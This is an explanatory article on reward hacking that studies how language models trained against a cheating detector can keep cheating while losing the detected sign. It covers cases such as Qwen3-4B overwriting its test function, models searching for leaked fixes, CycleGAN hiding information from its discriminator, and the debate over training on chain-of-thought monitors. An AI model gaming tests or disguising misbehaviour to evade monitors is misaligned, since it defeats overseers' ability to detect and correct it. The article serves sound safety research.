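# Reward hacking by removing identifiable properties: how a trained model can evade a detector and keep its task reward

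## What a penalty on a detected property rewards

Reward hacking occurs when a machine-learning system earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how its reward is computed, instead of doing what its designers intended. In large language models, it happens mostly during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model produces answers, an automatic procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. One common response is to add a detector that tests for an unwanted property, such as lying or cheating, and to lower the score of any answer it flags.

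A detector responds to an identifiable feature of an answer, which may not be the behaviour the developers object to. A model under training can therefore avoid the penalty either by stopping the misbehaviour or by continuing it in a form that lacks the feature. In the second case, the model keeps its reward and the detector no longer alerts the developers. AI safety researchers disagree about how often this happens and whether detectors should be used in training. A coding example shows the incentive with simple arithmetic.

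### A coding model and its tests

Suppose a developer gives a model a programming problem, runs tests on the model's code, and grants a reward, called the *task reward*, if the tests pass. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy* because it is in effect a rule for choosing outputs, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a given problem.

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built an environment of this kind for Qwen3-4B, a small language model, from medium and hard LeetCode coding problems. Code that compiled earned a reward of 0.5, and code that passed its tests earned another 3.0. They left one loophole, which let the submitted code redefine the function that ran the tests so that it checked nothing. Without countermeasures, the model learned to exploit this loophole in all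 ten training runs.

Besides overwriting the tests, a model can delete them, write special cases for the inputs under test, or exit early with a success code (Gui, 2026, *Coding or Cheating?*). Gui gave leading coding models twenty hard tasks from three large open-source projects. The sandbox held no trace of the answers, but nearly every model still searched for the finished fix. Gui attributes this to earlier training environments that leaked their answers, though the logs are weaker evidence for this cause than for the searching itself.

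Better tests would not solve this problem, because tests check only the end product. As *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out, a patch can pass every test even if the model retrieved the original developers' fix. The task reward is therefore an imperfect proxy for honest problem-solving.

The training algorithm uses only the proxy. For each problem, it samples a group of answers from the model (sixteen in the experiments of Wong and colleagues), scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. It then makes above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable. If an honest solution and a cheat both score 3.5, the algorithm reinforces them equally.

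### Behaviours and signs

A detector can score the model's output, its internal state, or its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. Some detectors are language models instructed to look for cheating. Others are *probes*, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. The *target behaviour* is what the developers want to stop, here passing the tests without solving the problem. The *sign* is the feature that the detector responds to, such as an edit to the test file or a comment describing a workaround. The sign usually accompanies the target behaviour.

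Two rates describe a detector's accuracy. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases it flags. Most detectors produce a score, and developers choose the threshold above which the detector flags a case. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The rates also depend on the examples used to measure them. Developers usually measure the true positive rate on examples of cheating from before training, so the figure no longer applies if training changes how cheating looks.

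Whether losing a detected property improves a model depends on what its developers want. For example, a detector might flag any edit to the test file. If the developers only want models to leave that file alone, a policy that stops editing it fully meets their goal. But if they want honest solutions, the edit is only a sign of a dishonest one, and a policy can reduce the flags just as much by leaving the file untouched and writing the expected outputs directly into its code.

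Strategic classification, a branch of computer science, studies the same problem in people who adapt to a decision rule. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a company that favours job applicants with many open-source contributions. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond to the rule improve. If skill leads to contributions but not the reverse, they may contribute more without becoming better engineers. Miller and colleagues count a response as improvement if it raises the true quality on average, and as gaming otherwise.

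A classifier that uses only a sign of skill does not always produce gaming, as their counterexample shows. In it, effort X raises skill Y, skill raises a visible score Z, and the classifier uses only Z. A person can change X, Z or both, at a cost of ½aᵀCa, where a lists the two changes and C is a symmetric 2×2 matrix with determinant 1. The off-diagonal entry C₁₂ sets how changing one affects the cost of changing the other. The person's best response changes X by −C₁₂ and Z by C₁₁. If C₁₂ is negative, raising effort and score together costs less than raising the score alone, so skill rises by −C₁₂ even though the classifier doesn't use it.

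A detector that responds only to a sign can therefore make a policy honest, provided that honesty is the easier way to lose the sign. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a model where people may improve, manipulate or do nothing. Their behaviour depends on how much effort improving and manipulating take relative to each other, and on how effective each is. When improving takes too much effort, everyone who acts manipulates, whatever the threshold. A coding model faces a similar situation on problems it can rarely solve, and Gui saw the most attempts to find the answer on those problems.

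### The combined reward

When developers train against a detector, the usual formula is

R = R_task − λD

where R_task is the task reward, D is 1 if the detector fires and 0 if it does not, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. A strategy that earns r on average and draws a flag in a share p of cases has an expected reward of r − λp.

In an example group of sixteen answers, with one point for passing and λ = 1, ten answers are honest, and six of those pass. The other six cheat and pass, and the detector flags five of them. The six honest passes and the one unflagged cheat score 1, while the four honest failures and the five flagged cheats score 0. The group's average is 7/16. Because the formula rewards any unflagged pass, whether honest or not, the update reinforces the unflagged cheat as strongly as each honest pass.

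In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced D with a graded detector score between 0 and 1. They point out that when λ is 1 or less, a detected cheat can still earn more reward than an honest failure, so the model still has an incentive to cheat on problems it is unlikely to solve honestly. In their 120-step runs with λ = 0.5, a penalty from their own detector hardly reduced cheating.

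Training on the combined reward can end in several ways:

- The policy stops cheating and solves what it can.
- It goes on cheating and loses only the sign. This is *evasion*: the target behaviour continues while the detector's score for it falls.
- It keeps both the cheating and the sign, because the penalty is too small or too rare to outweigh the task reward.
- Its ability at the task suffers, as it did in some of the runs where Wong and colleagues used heavy penalties.

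A developer who watches only the detector cannot tell honesty from evasion, since the flags dwindle in both cases.

The same problem arises in reverse when developers reward a property they want whenever a detector finds it. The policy may then produce only the appearance of that property. Wong and colleagues also trained a model to write short biographies, rewarding quality, accuracy and the number of facts. It learned to include more facts at the expense of accuracy, because the reward for adding them exceeded the penalty for errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If longer answers tend to be better only because informative answers are longer, a policy rewarded for length will write longer answers that are no more informative.

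These are instances of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms. In the regressional kind, the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so the highest scores are partly due to luck. In the extremal kind, hard optimisation leads to unusual cases where the old correlation fails. In the causal kind, the measure correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so changing the measure does not change the goal. In the adversarial kind, an agent manipulates the measure on purpose. The loss of the detectable sign is mainly a causal case, because deleting a comment does not repair the code beneath it. The model does not have to intend this, because the update in the group of sixteen would favour the unflagged cheat even if it had escaped detection by accident.

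Goodhart's law does not imply that every penalty backfires. According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimising a proxy typically improves the true objective at first and harms it only after the correlation between them breaks down. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the measure and the goal disagree by a very large amount.

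### An illustration with three strategies

The figures in this table are illustrative, not measured. In this example, the coding model can work honestly, cheat openly, or cheat without the sign.

| Strategy | Average task reward | Share flagged | Expected reward, λ = 1 | Expected reward, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.60 | 2% | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Open cheating | 1.00 | 90% | 0.10 | −3.50 |
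| Cheating without the sign | 0.95 | 10% | 0.85 | 0.45 |

At λ = 1, cheating without the sign earns a reward of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for honest work and 0.10 for open cheating. A developer who compared only the last two would be satisfied with the penalty. With no penalty, cheating without the sign earns 0.35 more than honest work. Each unit of λ reduces that lead by 0.08, because the detector flags such cheating in 10% of cases and honest work in 2%. Honest work earns more only when λ exceeds 0.35/0.08, or about 4.4.

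Meanwhile, each unit of λ widens the gap between signless and open cheating by 0.80, ten times as fast. So over most of its range, a larger penalty mainly strengthens the incentive to remove the sign. *Detection Avoidance* (Sanchirico, 2006) describes a related problem in law enforcement. It argues that punishing people for covering their tracks gives them a reason to do it less, but also to hide more carefully whatever covering up they still do. Sanchirico concludes that sanctions are a rather weak tool against concealment, and prefers changing how investigators gather evidence.

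No value of λ is enough if the detector flags signless cheating no more often than honest work. If it flags 2% of both, cheating keeps its lead of 0.35 whatever the value of λ. A slightly better detector may not help either. If it catches 3% of signless cheating, λ must exceed 35 for honest work to earn more than cheating, but honest work then has an expected reward of about −0.1. A policy that hands in nothing would do better, because it earns nothing and draws no flags. False positives therefore limit how large the penalty can usefully be. With these numbers, abandoning the task earns more than honest work once λ exceeds 30. Raising the reward for honest work can also help. If the model could solve 80% of its problems instead of 60%, a λ of about 1.9 would be enough.

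Wong and colleagues made a similar comparison for their LeetCode environment, using a simulated detector that was right 90% of the time. Cheating had an expected reward of 0.8, and an honest attempt about 1.25. Those figures are consistent with a penalty of 3.0, the same size as the reward for passing, if a cheating attempt receives 3.5 and loses 3.0 in nine cases out of ten. A fairly ordinary penalty was enough to make cheating the worse option because the simulated detector made its mistakes at random. No style of cheating was safer than any other, so the table's third strategy was not available.

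There is usually some way to evade a real detector and keep the task reward, and *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in Arbital's online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, explains why. If a search finds that X is the best option and a programmer adds a penalty that excludes X, the next-best option is often the one most like X that does not trigger the penalty. The argument applies only if the system searches among options by their results, the options are too varied for anyone to list, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they want. In noughts and crosses, anyone can inspect every square and see that forbidding the centre leaves no disguised centre to move to, but nobody can check the space of possible programs this way. In a reply below the article, the researcher Paul Christiano agreed with the reasoning but doubted that it would matter much, since nobody sensible would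 build a system that maximises one thing with an improvised penalty for its bad solutions. Rewards of the form R_task − λD have since become a standard subject of experiment, although a policy trained on such a reward need not maximise it.

Evasion also causes lasting *degradation* of the detector, which becomes worse at separating the target behaviour from acceptable behaviour. Suppose half of all answers are cheats. While the cheats have the property that the detector flags, an unflagged answer has about a 9% chance of being a cheat. Once the same cheats lose that property, the chance rises to 48%, so the absence of a flag gives the developer almost no information.

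### Why the best-paid policy need not be the one learned

The table ranks strategies by what they would earn, but training can reinforce only what the policy produces. Wong and colleagues drew 256 answers at each of 400 steps, about 100,000 in all. Cheating that appears once in ten thousand answers would come up about ten times in such a run, while cheating that appears once in ten million would almost certainly never come up. Starting rates can be low even for plain cheating. Jiang and colleagues found shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts by a somewhat larger model when the instructions did not invite shortcuts, and they went on to study models whose instructions did invite them.

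The other restraint is the KL penalty, which many developers add to keep the policy from drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model at the start of training. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own answers, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to answer y. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as setting how strongly training penalises movement away from the reference model.

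The best policy under this objective has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with the probabilities summing to 1, gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant. Hence

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

Training multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. An answer that has zero probability under the reference model therefore stays at zero, however high its reward.

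Suppose each strategy is a single answer with the expected reward from the table, and the reference model works honestly ten thousand times for every time it cheats without the sign. At λ = 1, signless cheating earns 0.27 more than honest work. With β = 0.1, that advantage multiplies the odds of signless cheating by about 15, which leaves honest work more than 600 times as likely. With β = 0.02, it multiplies them by about 730,000, which makes signless cheating 73 times as likely as honest work. The two are equally likely at a β of roughly 0.03. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point for all-or-nothing rewards that, as β shrinks, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs any difference in closeness to the reference model. A large β also holds back honest improvement, and it gives little protection if the reference model already tends to cheat without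 the sign.

Some of this restraint seems to operate without an explicit KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with training on fixed example answers. In one small test, they rewarded an image classifier for labelling even digits with any even digit and odd digits with any odd digit, so many different policies could score perfectly. Reinforcement learning settled on solutions close to the original model, while training on fixed labels could end up far from it. They attribute this to sampling, because a model that learns from its own answers changes by reweighting what it already does. The result offers only limited reassurance here, since it concerns a choice among solutions that score equally well, and in the table signless cheating scores better than honest work.

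The policy can learn gradually to cheat without showing the sign that the detector looks for. Once open cheating is common, some cheats will happen to show the sign less clearly than others, and each update favours those. If the penalty begins before cheating has spread, the updates have few cheats to select from, but if it begins afterwards, the policy already produces many different ones.

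## Earlier cases where the sign disappeared and the behaviour stayed

This kind of selection predates reinforcement learning on language models. In digital evolution, programs copy themselves with random errors and compete, so faster copiers take over the population. One researcher tried to filter out the faster copiers, but programs evolved that copied slowly only while his filter was measuring them.

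### Digital organisms that stopped replicating under test

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. One account concerns Charles Ofria's study of how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates. Organisms that performed certain tasks could run their code faster, and so replicate faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations separately from this benefit, so he tried to block every mutation that raised an organism's replication rate. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

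The isolated test was the detector, fast replication in that test was the sign, and fast replication in the main population was the target behaviour. For a while, replication rates in the population stayed constant, as Ofria intended. Then they started to rise, which the filter should have made impossible. He discovered that he had been giving the organisms the same inputs in every test. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, which Lehman and colleagues liken to playing dead in front of a predator. These organisms replicated faster than before in the main environment.

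Ofria next drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. One that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, after which it could benefit from the task in the population. This was worthwhile because the system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred. A mutant only had to pass once, and its unmutated copies could inherit its speed without another test.

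The fix that worked removed the separate test. Ofria tracked replication rates along each lineage and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Because this measured the same replication that gave an organism its advantage, an organism could not lower its measured rate without losing that advantage.

None of this required foresight, because mutation produced variants at random and the filter removed the ones whose speed it detected. The same collection describes a similar case involving GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. One project limited processor time to stop programs that ran indefinitely. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which kept them within the limit because sleeping uses no processor time, but they still never finished.

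These anecdotes show that evasion can arise by blind selection, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does, because the editors asked for surprising results and chose 32 accounts from 90 submissions.

### A photograph hidden in a map

CycleGAN, an image-translation method from 2017, provides a case with measurements. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. The method trains two networks together. Network F turns a photograph x into a map Fx, and network G turns a map into a photograph. Training makes two demands on them:

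- The maps must look real. A *discriminator*, a further network that learns to tell generated maps from genuine ones, penalises F when it succeeds.
- The photograph must survive the round trip. A reconstruction penalty grows with the difference between the original x and GFx, the photograph that G rebuilds from the map. (Matching penalties apply in the other direction.)

The two demands conflict because the same map can fit many photographs that differ in details such as the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. A proper map therefore does not hold enough information to recover the original photograph. The designers hoped that F would store what it could in the map's visible content.

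F, the network that turned photographs into maps, kept the photographic detail but made it almost invisible. The discriminator was the detector, and the sign was visible detail that no real map would have. Chu and colleagues noticed the hidden detail because G, the network that turned the maps back into photographs, produced reconstructions that were too accurate. One photograph showed black dots on a white roof. The generated map was plain grey there, yet G reproduced the dots exactly.

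To find the hidden information, they raised the local contrast of the map, which revealed fine texture in areas that had seemed blank. They then added random noise to the map. Noise with a standard deviation of about three brightness levels out of 256, too faint to see in the map, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Smoother noise, which varied over two pixels or more, had little effect. G was therefore rebuilding the photograph mostly from faint variation between neighbouring pixels, and much less from the map that a person sees. JPEG compression of the map destroyed the reconstruction.

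G, the receiving network, became more sensitive to the hidden signal as F learned to write it, since the reconstruction penalty rewarded both. Chu and colleagues searched for small changes to a map that would make G produce a photograph of their choice. They could start from almost any map and succeed with a change too faint to notice, and the change needed became smaller as training went on.

Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019), in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, suggest why the discriminator missed a signal that a contrast filter brings out. The discriminator is never given a real and a generated map of the same place to compare, so it has to learn what maps in general look like. They also found that the hidden signal can conceal obvious mistakes. In one test, CycleGAN turned video-game street scenes into diagrams that colour each object by category. It coloured a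 car as building and tree, then rebuilt the car perfectly from the wrong diagram, so a low reconstruction error was no longer evidence of a correct translation.

Bashkirova and colleagues tried two defences. One adds faint noise to the translated image before it reaches the second network, which garbles a faint signal but leaves the visible content readable. The other adds a discriminator that receives the original and the reconstruction side by side and tries to identify the fake. On a set of computer-generated human figures, the noise cut the translation error from 32.5 to 22.2, and the extra discriminator cut it to 23.6. Sensitivity to noise, which indicates how far the model relies on a hidden signal, fell from 6.5 to 1.1 with the noise and to 2.4 with the extra discriminator. Even with the extra discriminator, the model still tended to hide road markings.

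Another approach is to reduce the incentive to hide information. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a fourth channel to the map, so that the leftover information could be stored there instead of in the picture. *StegoGAN* (2024) similarly provides a separate place for information that has no counterpart in the target image, and uses noise to disrupt hidden encoding.

### Text representations and the fresh classifier

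CycleGAN's discriminator kept learning throughout, so updating a detector during training is not enough to prevent evasion. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured how much an updated detector can miss. They wanted a text classifier that could not take account of an author's race, gender or age. Their network had an encoder, which turned a tweet into a list of numbers (its *representation*), and a classifier that used the representation for a task, such as predicting whether the tweet had a positive or negative emoji. An *adversary*, a small neural network, tried to predict the author's race from the same representation. The encoder trained to minimise

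task loss − λ × adversary's loss

so it gained whenever the adversary did badly. The adversary was the detector, and the sign was whatever trace of race it had learned to use.

After 50 passes through the training data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than guessing, since the data were balanced to make chance accuracy 50%. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the *attacker*, on its representations. The attacker had the same architecture and used the same tweets as the adversary, but it was right 56.0% of the time. On tweets not used to train the encoder, its accuracy was 59.7%.

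The same happened with other tasks and attributes. The adversary's accuracy ended near 50% in each row of this table. The last two columns give the attacker's accuracy.

| Task | Attribute | No adversary in training | With an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
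| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

If we count only accuracy above 50% as recoverable signal, the training removed 59% of it in the first row and 16% in the third. Someone who relied on the adversary's score would have concluded that the training had removed almost all of it in both rows.

Strengthening the adversary had limited benefit. For the sentiment and race pair, larger adversaries brought no improvement. Tripling λ raised the attacker's accuracy to 60.2%, although the adversary's accuracy was still at chance. With λ at 5, the network no longer learned the sentiment task. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, the best result for this pair, but with ten the network also failed to learn the sentiment task.

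Elazar and Goldberg called the gap surprising and explained only part of it. Attackers also recovered the attributes from training tweets, with accuracies from 58.1% to 64.3%, which ruled out the explanation that the encoder had removed the attributes from those tweets and only failed to generalise. Some of the leaked information came from rare words, probably because the encoder had too few chances to adjust them. The leak may also arise because the encoder needs to defeat only the current adversary during training, whereas the attacker can train at length on a fixed encoder. This explanation is incomplete, because restarting the adversary from scratch at intervals did not help.

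An attacker with 56% accuracy does only slightly better than chance, and its success shows that the sentiment classifier could have used race, not that it did. The firmer result is that a new classifier may find information that the training adversary no longer can. Elazar and Goldberg therefore advise against trusting the adversary's score without an outside check, preferably on new data.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found a much larger gap in *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers and place words with similar uses near each other. Researchers had measured a word's gender bias by its position along the line from "she" to "he". One debiasing method, from 2016, set that position to zero for words that are not inherently about men or women. Another, from 2018, trained new embeddings with gender information concentrated in a single coordinate,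 which users could drop. Both greatly reduced bias by this measure.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words by the original measure and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters without seeing the labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of words after the 2016 method and 85.6% after the 2018 method, compared with 99.9% and 100% in embeddings without debiasing. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It correctly predicted the original bias for 88.88% of words after the 2016 method and 96.53% after the 2018 method.

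The bias remained because debiasing moved words relative to "he" and "she" but left most of their distances from one another unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer close to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A word's position between "he" and "she" had been a good indicator of bias but not its cause, so changing that position left the rest of the bias in place.

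Unlike Ofria's organisms, these embeddings gained nothing by keeping the attribute. The 2016 method edits finished vectors with a formula, so there was no training that could have produced a workaround. So a sign can disappear while the rest stays just because someone made the smallest change that would pass the detector.

### What linear concept erasure guarantees

*Concept erasure* means removing a chosen attribute from a representation. After adversarial training and the removal of gender directions had failed, some researchers looked for a method with a proof. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) provides one, but the proof covers only linear classifiers.

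Let X be the representation and Z the attribute. A linear predictor has the form b + WX, where b is a fixed vector and W a matrix of weights. X *linearly guards* Z if no such predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any non-negative loss function that is convex in the prediction. Convex losses include cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. Belrose and colleagues prove that this condition holds exactly when every class has the same average representation. One half of the proof is short. Replacing each prediction with the average prediction for its class cannot raise a convex loss on average, so

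E[L(b + WX, Z)] ≥ E[L(b + W·E[X|Z], Z)]

If the class averages E[X|Z] are all equal, the right-hand side is the loss of a constant guess, so no choice of b and W can achieve a lower loss than the best constant guess.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible in mean squared distance. It rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance, removes the directions that correlate with the attribute, and undoes the rescaling. In a test on short biographies, it reduced a linear classifier for gender to chance, while accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

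A newly trained linear classifier therefore does no better than an old one, which the adversary's score could not guarantee. The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear classifiers or to accuracy. Suppose each case is described by a single number, which is −1 for half of class A, +1 for the other half, and 0 for every member of class B. Both classes average 0, so the guarantee holds, but squaring the number separates them perfectly. Even the linear rule "call it A if the value exceeds ½" sorts 75% of cases correctly when the classes are equally common. This does not contradict the theorem, which applies to convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

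The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested LEACE on representations of celebrity faces from four vision models, with 85 pairs of attributes. A classifier's score was the probability that it ranked a random face with the attribute above a random face without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as the theorem requires. On new faces, linear classifiers scored between 0.538 and 0.554 and small neural networks between 0.863 and 0.903.

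They also applied LEACE to chest X-rays, to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. The linear check on the fitting data again gave exactly 0.5. But among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker still scored 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure. LEACE equalises averages over the whole population, so differences within a diagnosis can remain.

Erasure methods have since become more effective against nonlinear classifiers. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tested several of them in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, partly on the tweet collection that Elazar and Goldberg had used for race. On a fine-tuned language model, the best earlier methods left nonlinear classifiers 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method brought the classifiers close to chance by repeatedly transforming the representation to reduce a measure of statistical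 dependence that is zero only if the attribute and the representation are independent. This usually reduced accuracy on the main task, but less when the language model was more capable.

Even if every classifier researchers try performs at chance, one they haven't tried might still recover the attribute. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) describe a choice between linear methods, whose erasure is provable but incomplete, and nonlinear methods, which erase more in tests but lack a firm guarantee. They prove that erasure is complete if the new representation is independent of the attribute and a decoder can perfectly rebuild the original representation from the new one and the attribute together, but add that training on finite data may not meet those conditions. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide an attribute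 from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They note that, in the worst case, the attribute could be present in encrypted form.

LEACE edits a model's representations after training. Belrose and colleagues suggest also using it during training, but leave open whether the optimiser would then get around it by encoding the attribute in an entirely nonlinear way. That would also be evasion, but of a mathematical constraint rather than a detector.

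### A defeat device, and a hand that only seemed to grasp

Volkswagen's diesel software closely resembles Ofria's first result, except that engineers wrote it on purpose. The detector was the laboratory emissions test, and the sign was a high nitrogen oxide reading. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice to the company, the software used the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure to detect when a test was under way. It then turned the emission controls fully on, so the test results looked as good as those of a clean car. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment.

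In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people watch pairs of short clips and pick the one that came closer to a grasp. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be holding it. Training had rewarded a sign of success, and the policy produced that sign without a grasp. This differs from the earlier cases, in which training or selection penalised a sign of something unwanted and the system dropped the sign.

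Lehman and colleagues report a similar case, in which creatures that Peter Krcah bred to jump scored well without jumping. He first scored the height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures grew into tall towers that did not move. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. Creatures evolved a heavy head on a long pole and toppled over, which swung the foot into the air.

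A false sign is often easier to expose than a missing one because it gives an inspector something definite to check, such as whether the ball moves with the hand or what the creature does on video. An inspector has nothing to prompt a check when the sign is missing.

### How the cases compare with training a language model

In all these cases, the detector gave no warning that the behaviour remained. Two were discovered because a result was better than the detector's reading should have allowed. Replication rates rose in a population where Ofria had supposedly prevented this, and dots on a roof were restored from a blank patch of map. The others were discovered through a measurement that had not shaped the system, such as a new classifier or a drive on the open road. A detector kept out of a language model's training would provide the same kind of check.

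These cases are only a partial guide to language models because the training differs. In CycleGAN and in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, the network trained on the gradient of the detector's score, which shows how each number in the output should change to lower that score. A language model in reinforcement learning usually receives only a score for a whole answer, and it has to produce an evasive answer by chance before training can reinforce it. That should make evasion slower. On the other hand, developers often leave a language model's detector fixed, which should make evasion easier than it was in these cases, where the discriminators and adversaries kept learning.

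The starting points also differ. A language model may bring honest habits from earlier training, and a KL penalty can keep it close to those habits, but Ofria's organisms had nothing comparable to either.

The experiments on text and images also measured information, whereas a developer who trains against lying or cheating cares about behaviour. A model can encode race without discriminating, and many harmless facts about a model will stay recoverable however it behaves. Showing that information survives a penalty is therefore only indirect evidence that a behaviour would survive one.

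The systems that evolved or learned in these cases had no information about tests. Ofria's organisms found the right response to his inputs by mutation. A language model is trained on a lot of text about tests, monitors and ways to cheat them, so it might reach an evasive answer by reasoning, as Volkswagen's engineers did, and need far fewer attempts.

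## The case against training on a detector

Some researchers think developers should not train on detectors at all, or at least not on those that read a model's reasoning or internal state. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known statement of this view in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. One reason is that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts", meaning thoughts at odds with what the developers want, selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He adds, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", where interpretability means the effort to read what is going on inside a model.

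Some arithmetic shows where the two parts come from. If a share m of the policy's answers misbehave, and the detector has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f, it flags a share

mt + (1 − m)f

of all answers. Suppose m is 40%, t is 90% and f is 2%, so the detector flags 37.2% of answers. If the policy misbehaves half as often, that falls to 19.6%. If it misbehaves as often as before but the detector catches only half as many cases, it falls to 19.2%. The penalty shrinks by almost the same amount either way, but the second policy keeps all the reward it gets from cheating.

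### How much of the model to leave alone

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned this worry into a rule in 2025. He argues that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the method the model uses to produce it or the technique people use to inspect that method. He calls breaking this rule "the most forbidden technique" and warns, "You will rapidly lose your ability to know what is going on". Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes the rule alongside Yudkowsky's statement and calls the argument "100% right" for straightforward training of language models.

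For the coding model, the rule permits a penalty on submitted code that overwrites the tests, but forbids a penalty based on a probe or the chain of thought. A policy can also evade a detector that reads only its code, but that risk is acceptable under the rule because developers can still inspect the policy's reasoning and internal state.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects even to training on outputs. He mainly criticises reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises his view that this training fixes some problems but also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, so the remaining problems become harder to find. Wentworth compares it to a software executive paying developers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard. The developers write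 programs that fail silently, and the customers are no better off. Engineers usually improve a product by watching it fail and repairing it, which they can't do if they don't see the failures.

Yudkowsky gives a related reason to distrust human feedback. People who rate answers make systematic errors, so a model that learns perfectly to please them also learns to exploit those errors. But feedback does fix some faults, and Wentworth's conclusion depends on how serious the remaining hidden faults are. That conclusion would also rule out the way leading companies now make their models helpful, so defenders of detectors reply that all training relies on imperfect proxies.

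Bronson Schoen, a safety researcher, argues that whatever developers train on, they need a *held-out detector*, which they keep out of training and use only to check the result. He was commenting on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* by Neel Nanda, a co-author of the LeetCode experiments who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. If developers train on behaviour, they can still check further up the causal chain, first at the chain of thought and then at the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, the obvious possibility is that the activations now conceal it, and developers have nothing further upstream to check.

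Schoen also thinks AI companies have the burden of proof backwards. He expects them to use any method that helps with capabilities or deployment unless someone has already shown that it causes concealment. His examples include Anthropic's early training on chains of thought and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules. Schoen says OpenAI adopted deliberative alignment without showing that it avoids concealment. The second example is weaker than it may sound, because *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* notes that in the original version the judge used during reinforcement learning did not see the reasoning. However, an earlier stage did train on written reasoning. The same essay mentions that Anthropic has repeatedly trained on chains of thought by accident, which suggests that a rule against doing so can fail through carelessness alone.

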